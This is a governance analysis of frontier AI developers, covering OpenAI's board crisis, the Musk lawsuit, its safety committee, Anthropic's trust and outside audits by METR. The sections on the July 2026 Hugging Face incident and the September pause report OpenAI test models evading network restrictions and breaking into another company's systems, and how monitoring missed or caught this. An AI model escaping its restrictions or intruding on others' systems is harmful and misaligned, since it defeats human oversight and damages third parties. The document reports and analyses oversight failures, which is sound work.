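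The independent review attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, but McCauley's testimony suggests that the two overlapped. Directors can't supervise safety if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews. Still, there is no public evidence that the four directors were trying to stop a particular release.

The OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 lasted five days. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to leave credible, because they could resign together without losing their income. If they had left, the directors would have kept their legal powers over a company with almost no staff.

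The employees' shares also gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was already arranging the share sale of February 2024, and the buyer could have withdrawn if the company was collapsing. But Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on safety, testified that at the time she saw Altman's return as the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. An employee could therefore want him back for reasons other than money, although her testimony doesn't establish the motives of some 700 colleagues.

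In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the episode with Idan Reiter, says the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". Altman still runs OpenAI, while the directors whom Fried considers safety-minded and leading researchers who shared their concerns have left. Fried's description is mostly accurate, although D'Angelo voted for the dismissal and still sits on both of OpenAI's boards. It is weaker as an argument against giving directors such power, because Fried compares the outcome with what the directors wanted, not with what would have happened if they had done nothing, and some of the researchers might have left anyway.

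It is also possible that the directors had a useful power and used it badly. They gave employees no convincing explanation and had no successor they would accept. A better-prepared board might have upheld its decision, especially if Microsoft had stayed neutral. This may not be tested at OpenAI. Fried argues that the present directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, but he doesn't expect them to do "anything crazy" in the near future.

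### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing the charity" to enrich themselves, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, and the removal of both men from their posts. Altman rejected the accusation and testified that OpenAI could not have raised the money it needed without a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI also argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor of his company, xAI.

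The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because it found that Musk had sued too late. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had put profit ahead of the mission. The jury also did not judge how safe OpenAI's models were. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk said he would appeal.

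Musk's defeat leaves the two attorneys general as the main outside enforcers of OpenAI's mission. If he had won, a court might have undone the restructuring at the request of a private person.

The testimony is more useful to an auditor than the verdict because witnesses had to answer questions under oath about matters that OpenAI normally keeps confidential. But they also had reasons to present themselves well, since McCauley was explaining her own vote and OpenAI's current leaders were defending their company.

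### The safety committee's two requests for delay

Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. In November 2025 he said OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. He declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a model (Fortune, 2025).

Six months later, on 12 May 2026, he testified in court that there had been two formal requests for delay and that the committee's requests for more information had held up other models. He said he had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain.

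His testimony is the best available evidence that the SSC uses its power. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because the committee can slow a launch without a confrontation by not finishing its review until it gets better data. It can also draw on OpenAI's safety staff, although they work for the company and not for the committee. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, put the number of safety staff at about 200.

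Outsiders don't know which two models the committee delayed, for how long, or how much the delays hurt the business, so the lack of pushback is hard to interpret. OpenAI's executives may respect the committee enough to accept a delay that hurts the business, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did little harm, such as three more days of testing before an unannounced launch. An auditor could tell which by checking how far each launch date moved, what competitors were about to release, and whether any committee member had wanted a longer delay than the committee requested.

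### Who knew what in the July 2026 incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were undergoing tests, and no person had told them to do it.

The table shows how the warnings moved through the company. It draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and on Not For Private Gain.

| Date | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model getting around its restrictions | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
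| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a test | They advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after an internal service failed | It made repairs, and tests resumed within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff investigated an alert and connected it to Hugging Face | They began stopping the tests |
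| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI announced its role |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Nearly six weeks passed between the first sighting and the formal incident, and even then the people in charge had incomplete information. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the earlier rules had left employees unsure who had that authority.

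No public document gives the date when the SSC first heard about any of this. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls and their impact. Three days later a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go over the results with the committee once the review was complete. But the company did not mention the committee when it published its findings on 26 August.

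The SSC therefore received information after the break-in and had some part in the investigation. The public can't tell whether the SSC knew about the warnings in May and June, ordered any of the new controls, or had to approve the return to normal work.

The more charitable explanation is that the committee didn't know about the warnings because employees never passed them on. OpenAI's account supports this, since the May sighting didn't even reach the leaders of the July response in a form they understood. A stricter critic could reply that the committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and should have asked beforehand who was watching the most dangerous tests. Part-time directors without their own staff might easily have failed to ask.

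It is also unclear how much money had to do with the failure. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and explains that the company had previously concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work. Saving computing power may have been a reason for leaving the tests out, but OpenAI does not give it as one.

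### The two pauses

In late July OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. When it announced the pause on 18 August, it described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company slowed Astra's development and paused activities that didn't meet stricter security standards, as its own Preparedness Framework required.

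OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. On 20 September another model got around its network restrictions, and the company again stopped running its most capable models, this time until 1 October. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the controls introduced after the first incident had been insufficient.

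*OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) summarises an interview that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, gave to MIT Technology Review. Chen described the earlier break-ins as accidents from one cluster of tests in May and June, and said OpenAI had since dropped the flawed procedures. The September incident weakens this defence because it happened under the new procedures. But OpenAI's monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, whereas earlier that summer the company had taken weeks to recognise what was happening.

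The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will give up research time. Its competitors did not pause, and Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Chen also said OpenAI had moved 5–10% of its computing resources from training to safety. If that shift lasts, it could be a larger sacrifice for the company than a two-week pause.

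OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. Its models had just broken into another company, attorneys general were already investigating it, and another incident could have brought lawsuits and frightened customers. Safety and commercial interests could also both explain its decision to postpone its stock market listing. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both calling for AI development to slow down at the time (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*), but investors might also have been reluctant to buy shares during a series of security failures.

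Each pause came after a failure. OpenAI did not mention a board committee when it announced the August pause, so management appears to have made the decision. It remains unclear whether the SSC could impose a pause on executives who wanted to continue.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws that attackers could have misused it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make such decisions, but the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly took part in this one. It isn't clear whether the trustees asked for the limits, approved them, or only heard about them in advance.

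In the prospectus, the founders said Anthropic had given up revenue by holding back its most capable model, but they did not say how much. A limited release can also help a company commercially by saving scarce computing capacity, attracting publicity, and giving the first customers a reason to pay more. Anthropic's later conduct fits the safety explanation better than the commercial one. In November 2026 it offered one underlying model in two versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. A company that was only short of computing capacity would have had little reason to divide its customers this way.

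Whatever part the trustees played, there is no sign that they disagreed with management about Mythos, so the case doesn't show whether they could have imposed the same limits on a chief executive who opposed them. In June 2026 Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's structure had not been tested yet, and Mythos does not seem to have tested it.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, and Amodei announced that the company would not give way. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts.

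The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can discourage other defence suppliers from using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

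Anthropic's supporters can point out that it lost business it already had, which is a better test of a principle than turning down a hypothetical customer. The government also has a serious argument, because elected officials answer to voters for how the armed forces behave, and a supplier that can alter its models could interfere with military operations. The appeals court majority accepted that this ability was a security risk. A more cynical explanation is that the refusal helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers who share its views, but its leaders could hardly have counted on that when they risked a dispute with the US government.

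The pressure in this case came from a government, so Anthropic's protections against investors were of little use. The trust can choose directors who will tolerate a falling share price, but it can't stop officials from cancelling contracts or discouraging other customers. The public doesn't know whether the board or the trustees had any say in the refusal.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed the contract. Unless the committee had followed the negotiations from the start, its part-time members would have had little time to examine the terms. The quick replacement also shows that when a developer is cautious, its customer may go to a competitor.

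### Why the public record is incomplete

Outsiders learned about these cases through a boardroom crisis, a lawsuit, a break-in at another company, a public dispute with the government, and a company's description of its own restraint. Cases that surface in these ways aren't a fair sample, and nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable public record, so an auditor can't use these cases to tell whether boards with a mission guardian behave better than ordinary ones.

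Even in a well-documented case, the public record depends heavily on what the company chooses to release. OpenAI published a long technical report on the July incident, but the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not provided the logs he had asked for. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. OpenAI may have needed part of that time to find the breach in its own records.

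Employees are an important alternative source of information, but they may be afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that examined the incident. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link their dismissal to METR or the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

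Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations. A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, but the three wrote that dismissals like theirs were making current employees afraid to speak up. If they are right, auditors will find it harder to learn about the next incident, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

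The largest gap in the evidence is the releases that nobody questioned. If executives persuade a committee that a model needs no review, or a worried employee keeps quiet, outsiders can't distinguish the launch from one that followed a careful assessment. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, customers could not have known that anyone would later dispute whether it had needed a safety review. McCauley testified about it two and a half years later, and only because Musk had sued over something else.

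## What outside auditors and ratings have found

Outsiders assess AI developers in two main ways. Some grade what the companies publish, which lets them compare many developers but shows them little about how each one makes decisions. Others review confidential material and learn much more, but they need the company's consent to see it and sometimes to publish their findings.

### Ratings from public information

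The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

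| Developer | Overall score (4.0 is an A) | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

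Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns who controls the company. For six of the nine developers, the experts received little more evidence on control than the words "For-profit company". Meta's entry, for example, did not mention Mark Zuckerberg's votes. The entry on OpenAI described the nonprofit's control and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but not that most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's B therefore mostly reflects its published governance design and its whistleblowing policy.

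The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 criteria. One was having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, on which Anthropic got zero and OpenAI and Google each got ten. This suggests that Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, like its safety framework, doesn't guarantee that complaints about the chief executive reach a director. However, the institute also gave zeros where it found no information.

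The experts also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers in line with their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which has a reasonable policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only the companies' risk management, mainly from their published policies. In its 2025 ratings, which it has since updated, it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them above "weak". It placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the institute's experts put Meta far behind. SaferAI marked Google down for making few firm commitments, even though it thought some of the company's safety research was good. A developer's rank can therefore depend on how much weight the rater gives to commitments and to safety research. The institute also uses SaferAI's indicators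 and evidence to grade safety frameworks, so when both criticise the same framework, their judgments are far from independent.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind told the Guardian that neither rating took all its safety work into account. The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Companies can reduce this problem by disclosing more, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

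Another objection is that the institute advocates for a cause. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both fall under information sharing, so they don't affect the governance grades. But a reader who disagrees with the institute about superintelligence has a reason to trust the separate grades more than the overall score.

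### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

On 20 October 2026, METR, the nonprofit research group that had also examined OpenAI's July incident, published a review of the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this part on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are about the models' aims. Anthropic considers severe and pervasive hidden misalignment very unlikely, judging from earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. The rest are mainly about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

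In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

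A director who read only the two conclusions would think that METR and Anthropic agreed, but their disagreement becomes important with the next model. Good training and safeguards might also work on a stronger model, but the argument that a model is too weak to do much harm becomes less convincing with every improvement. If Anthropic's methods would miss a higher risk, its executives could one day approve an equally reassuring report about a dangerous model.

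Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check its facts against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

METR had made a similar criticism before. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR was more favorable that spring in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting reviewers who criticize it publicly. But it has now published two Risk Reports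 whose reasoning METR found too weak in places. That raises the question of whether employees made the same criticisms first and, if so, what executives did about them.

### More access and more redactions

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

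On 5 November, METR published two assessments based on deeper access: its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

| METR's assessment | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
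|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (20 October) | The internal Risk Report only | Veto and redaction, neither used | Risk probably low, but Anthropic's grounds are weak |
| Automated research (5 November) | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Risk low, but the models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |
| Research acceleration (5 November) | Extensive non-public data | Redaction of non-public information, used heavily | METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence |

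An outside auditor can offer a second opinion on whether a model has crossed an early warning threshold. Companies use these thresholds to decide when stricter precautions apply, so they have a reason to conclude that a model falls just short. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold.

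The acceleration assessment shows a drawback of deep access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The concern is legitimate because details of how a company automates its research would be valuable to rivals. But readers now have to trust METR's account of how it reached its conclusions. They know how much is missing only because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

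Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems that a company has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of model activity for cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and in July it reported three. In August, while gathering records for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

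METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in early 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to study the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

### What makes an auditor credible

An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can be misled as easily by an honest selection as by a dishonest one. With the best access, the auditor chooses which releases and documents to examine and whom to interview. At the highest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, an auditor would check continuously and could catch a company trying to deceive them. METR's October review fell far short of that level. Its six embedded staff might get closer if they can also read board minutes, which access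 to the same systems as a risk team doesn't necessarily allow.

Taking payment from a developer threatens an evaluator's independence. The AI Safety Index criticised Google DeepMind and OpenAI for paying some of their outside testers. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about financial ties, governance links and commercial dependence between them and their evaluators. METR relies on donations, so it doesn't lose a fee when it criticises a developer. It could still lose its access, which matters just as much because its work depends on it.

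Embedding evaluators creates a subtler problem, because people who work in a company's office for months come to like their colleagues and may start to see a launch date as they do. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would a fixed contract that management can't end early. Having someone other than management choose the auditor would be better still. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already approves the reviewers for some outside reviews of Risk Reports, and OpenAI's nonprofit could hire an auditor with its own money.

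An auditor who is free to publish can still leave some material out. METR saw drafts both with and without redactions when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). A reviewer with both versions can tell the public whether the missing passages would change the conclusion. The auditor could also give a full version to someone who represents the public, such as the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit.

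### Who should set the standards?

Two honest auditors could read the same meeting minutes and reach different opinions, because nobody has settled how much evidence is enough or how independent a committee has to be. David Manheim and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that a fixed set of standards would not solve this, since AI changes too quickly and inconsistent standards would multiply. They proposed a permanent board to develop and update the standards.

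Financial auditing offers a precedent. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a board to set standards for auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from advising the company than from auditing it. A similar board for AI could bar auditors from selling advice to the developers they audit and re-examine some of their work to see who was too lenient.

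The main objection is that audits can become a formality. Once a standard exists, companies learn to produce the required paperwork, and an auditor can confirm that it is complete without checking whether the model is safe. In the AI Safety Index, experts similarly warned that the new audit laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously. A standards board would also need members who understand advanced AI, and many of those people work for developers or hope to.

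The proposal from Brundage and colleagues has a related weakness. Brundage wrote it with people from METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, which would be natural candidates to carry out the audits. These people know the work better than anyone else, but their recommendation could also bring their employers more of it.

These objections support designing the standard well more than they support having none. If a standard required only that a safety committee exist, developers could comply on paper without changing how they make decisions. Paperwork would be less likely to suffice if the auditor had to select ten releases and trace each decision back to the evidence. Such audits would also cost more, so developers would probably lobby for the weaker standard.

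### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on the largest AI developers, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

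| Rule | Start | What it requires on governance | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework that covers how the company reviews risks before release or extensive internal use, and its internal governance practices; an anonymous channel for staff concerns | Incident reports to the state within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published framework covering the same points | Incident reports within 72 hours |
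| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | A published framework covering the same points; an anonymous channel for staff concerns | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Responsibility for serious risks at every level of the company, including oversight by a board committee or independent body | Reports to the EU's AI Office |

None of the state laws regulates how a company's board is structured. The laws don't require a safety committee or directors without a financial interest, and they give nobody outside management the power to stop a launch. A company whose founder makes every release decision could comply by describing that arrangement and then following it.

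The EU code goes further by having signatories agree that a board committee or other suitable independent body will oversee these risks, and that at least one member of the management body will be responsible for supporting and monitoring the work. They also need someone, such as the head of internal audit, to assure the board that the process is adequate. The Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though the companies may have one that they don't mention there. Even the EU code leaves companies free to decide who elects the directors and what they may own.

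No rule in the table changes directors' fiduciary duties either. But the state laws may make the Caremark duty to monitor critical risks easier to enforce at Delaware companies, because they set specific safety rules that developers could violate. Shareholders would now have a stronger basis for suing a board that never asked whether its company was following its own SB 53 framework.

The Illinois audit is the strongest of the four outside checks, but it covers only whether the developer complied with the law, and the developer hires the auditor. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for AI safety. If nobody develops them by 2028, the first auditors will largely decide for themselves what counts as a satisfactory audit, and developers will be able to choose among those auditors.

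### A worked test: can anyone outside management stop a release?

The auditor first has to define what it means for someone outside management to be able to stop a release. "Outside management" means a person or body that the chief executive can't dismiss or overrule. "Stop" means that the model stays unreleased until that person or body agrees, so the power to replace the chief executive a month later isn't enough. The test covers only the company's own arrangements. It excludes government intervention, such as the US Commerce Department's order in June 2026 that Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model, issued on national security grounds within days of the launch.

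| Evidence | What the auditor needs | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The certificate of incorporation, the rules of the committee or trust, any contract that gives it a say over releases, and the rules for changing its members | No binding document grants the power, or management can waive it or replace the people who hold it |
| Dates | For each major release in the past two years, when the body received the risk report and when the model launched | The report arrived after the launch, or too late for anyone to read it |
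| Interviews | Members of the body, the staff who tested the model, the manager responsible for the launch date, and people who objected and have since left | They disagree about who can stop a launch, or objections never reached the body |
| Past decisions | Every delay that the body requested, and every release that safety staff opposed | A launch went ahead against the body's decision, or the body never learned of serious opposition |
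| A rehearsal | A practice order to halt a launch, given without warning | Staff ignore the order or ask the chief executive whether to obey it |

The rehearsal is useful for testing powers that nobody has used, because a practice order would show whether staff recognised the committee's authority. At OpenAI, for example, it could show whether the safety committee may order a research model to be cut off and whether the engineers on duty know that.

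The public evidence is enough for a provisional finding on the design of each company's arrangements, but rarely on their operation.

| Developer | Design | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly met. The SSC may reverse a release decision, but directors who also sit on the company's board can probably replace its members | Some evidence, from the chair's testimony about two requested delays |
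| Anthropic | Not shown for most releases. The board and the trust must approve only Risk Reports that rely heavily on the risks from competitors' models | Not shown. The trustees' part in limiting Mythos is unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Not shown. The company has not identified a body that can halt a release independently of its executives | No public evidence |
| Meta | Not shown. The Chief AI Officer approves releases, and the safety framework doesn't specify any power for the board over them | No public evidence |

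"Not shown" does not mean "failed". A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence declines to give an opinion, and the same rule makes sense here. For OpenAI, the unpublished document on the committee's authority and the dates of the two delays might be enough to change "partly met" to a firm pass or failure.

Anthropic's directors may not see a Risk Report until executives have approved it, so the difficulty there may have more to do with timing than with legal power. The company could solve much of this problem by sending directors the draft, with the employees' criticisms attached, a week or two earlier.

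## How mission-protecting structures have worked at other companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures are too young to have much of a track record, but other companies have tried for decades to protect a mission from investors. The closest precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board could overrule the company's owner on some questions. The arrangement lasted about twenty years before it publicly broke down. Danish foundations have controlled large companies for longer and with less trouble, though their missions seldom conflict with profit.

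### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods conglomerate Unilever bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share power. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the arrangement, drawing on the merger documents.

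Unilever appointed Ben & Jerry's chief executive and so controlled the company's money, staff and daily operations. An eleven-member board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the company's name in ways that a majority of directors reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever filled two of the board's seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

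For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 to keep open a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the chief executive had proposed closing.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which ran until the end of 2022. It said that selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories was inconsistent with its values. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly objected. Israeli law does not let a seller refuse customers because of where they are, so leaving the territories would have meant leaving Israel altogether.

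At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Avi Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him ownership of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories.

The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever and settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2024 the board sued again over that agreement, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and social media posts.

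In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which forced out Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the second lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Ben & Jerry's then added three independent directors with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). In September Magnum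 accused Mittal of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*), but Magnum has an interest in discrediting the old board.

The new directors may prove independent in practice. A good test is whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with", a question Cohen raised in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026).

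### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value soon after the 2021 announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results three days later, so the dispute explains only part of the fall. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, which leaves even more time for other causes.

The pension funds' sales were too small to explain losses on that scale. Gioino puts them at almost $1 billion in total, less than 1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced in September 2022 that he would retire, but besides the dispute, he had failed to buy a large consumer health business and faced an activist investor. The dispute clearly cost Unilever money, took up lawyers' time and damaged goodwill. To estimate the loss, an analyst could start by comparing Unilever's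 share price with those of similar companies over the three days before the results.

### The case for letting investors remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward executives for raising the share price but can't easily reward someone for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure the result. They add that if mission guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can dismiss them for doing the job badly.

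Critics usually expect the guardians of a company's mission to do too little and give in to investors, founders and employees. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, hurting both investors and the mission. They call this "double trouble" and see it at Ben & Jerry's and in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. They propose a "kill switch", a rule that would let a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

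Fried and Reiter are right that guardians can misuse power, and few people would design the Ben & Jerry's board the same way again. But the case supports that claim more than it supports their remedy. They argue that the boycott fell outside the board's mandate, because the founding documents tied the mission to the company's historical causes and described it as nonpartisan. If so, a clearer mandate, with a quick way to settle disputes about its limits, might have prevented the crisis. OpenAI could face a similar dispute, since it has not published its definition of "safety and security".

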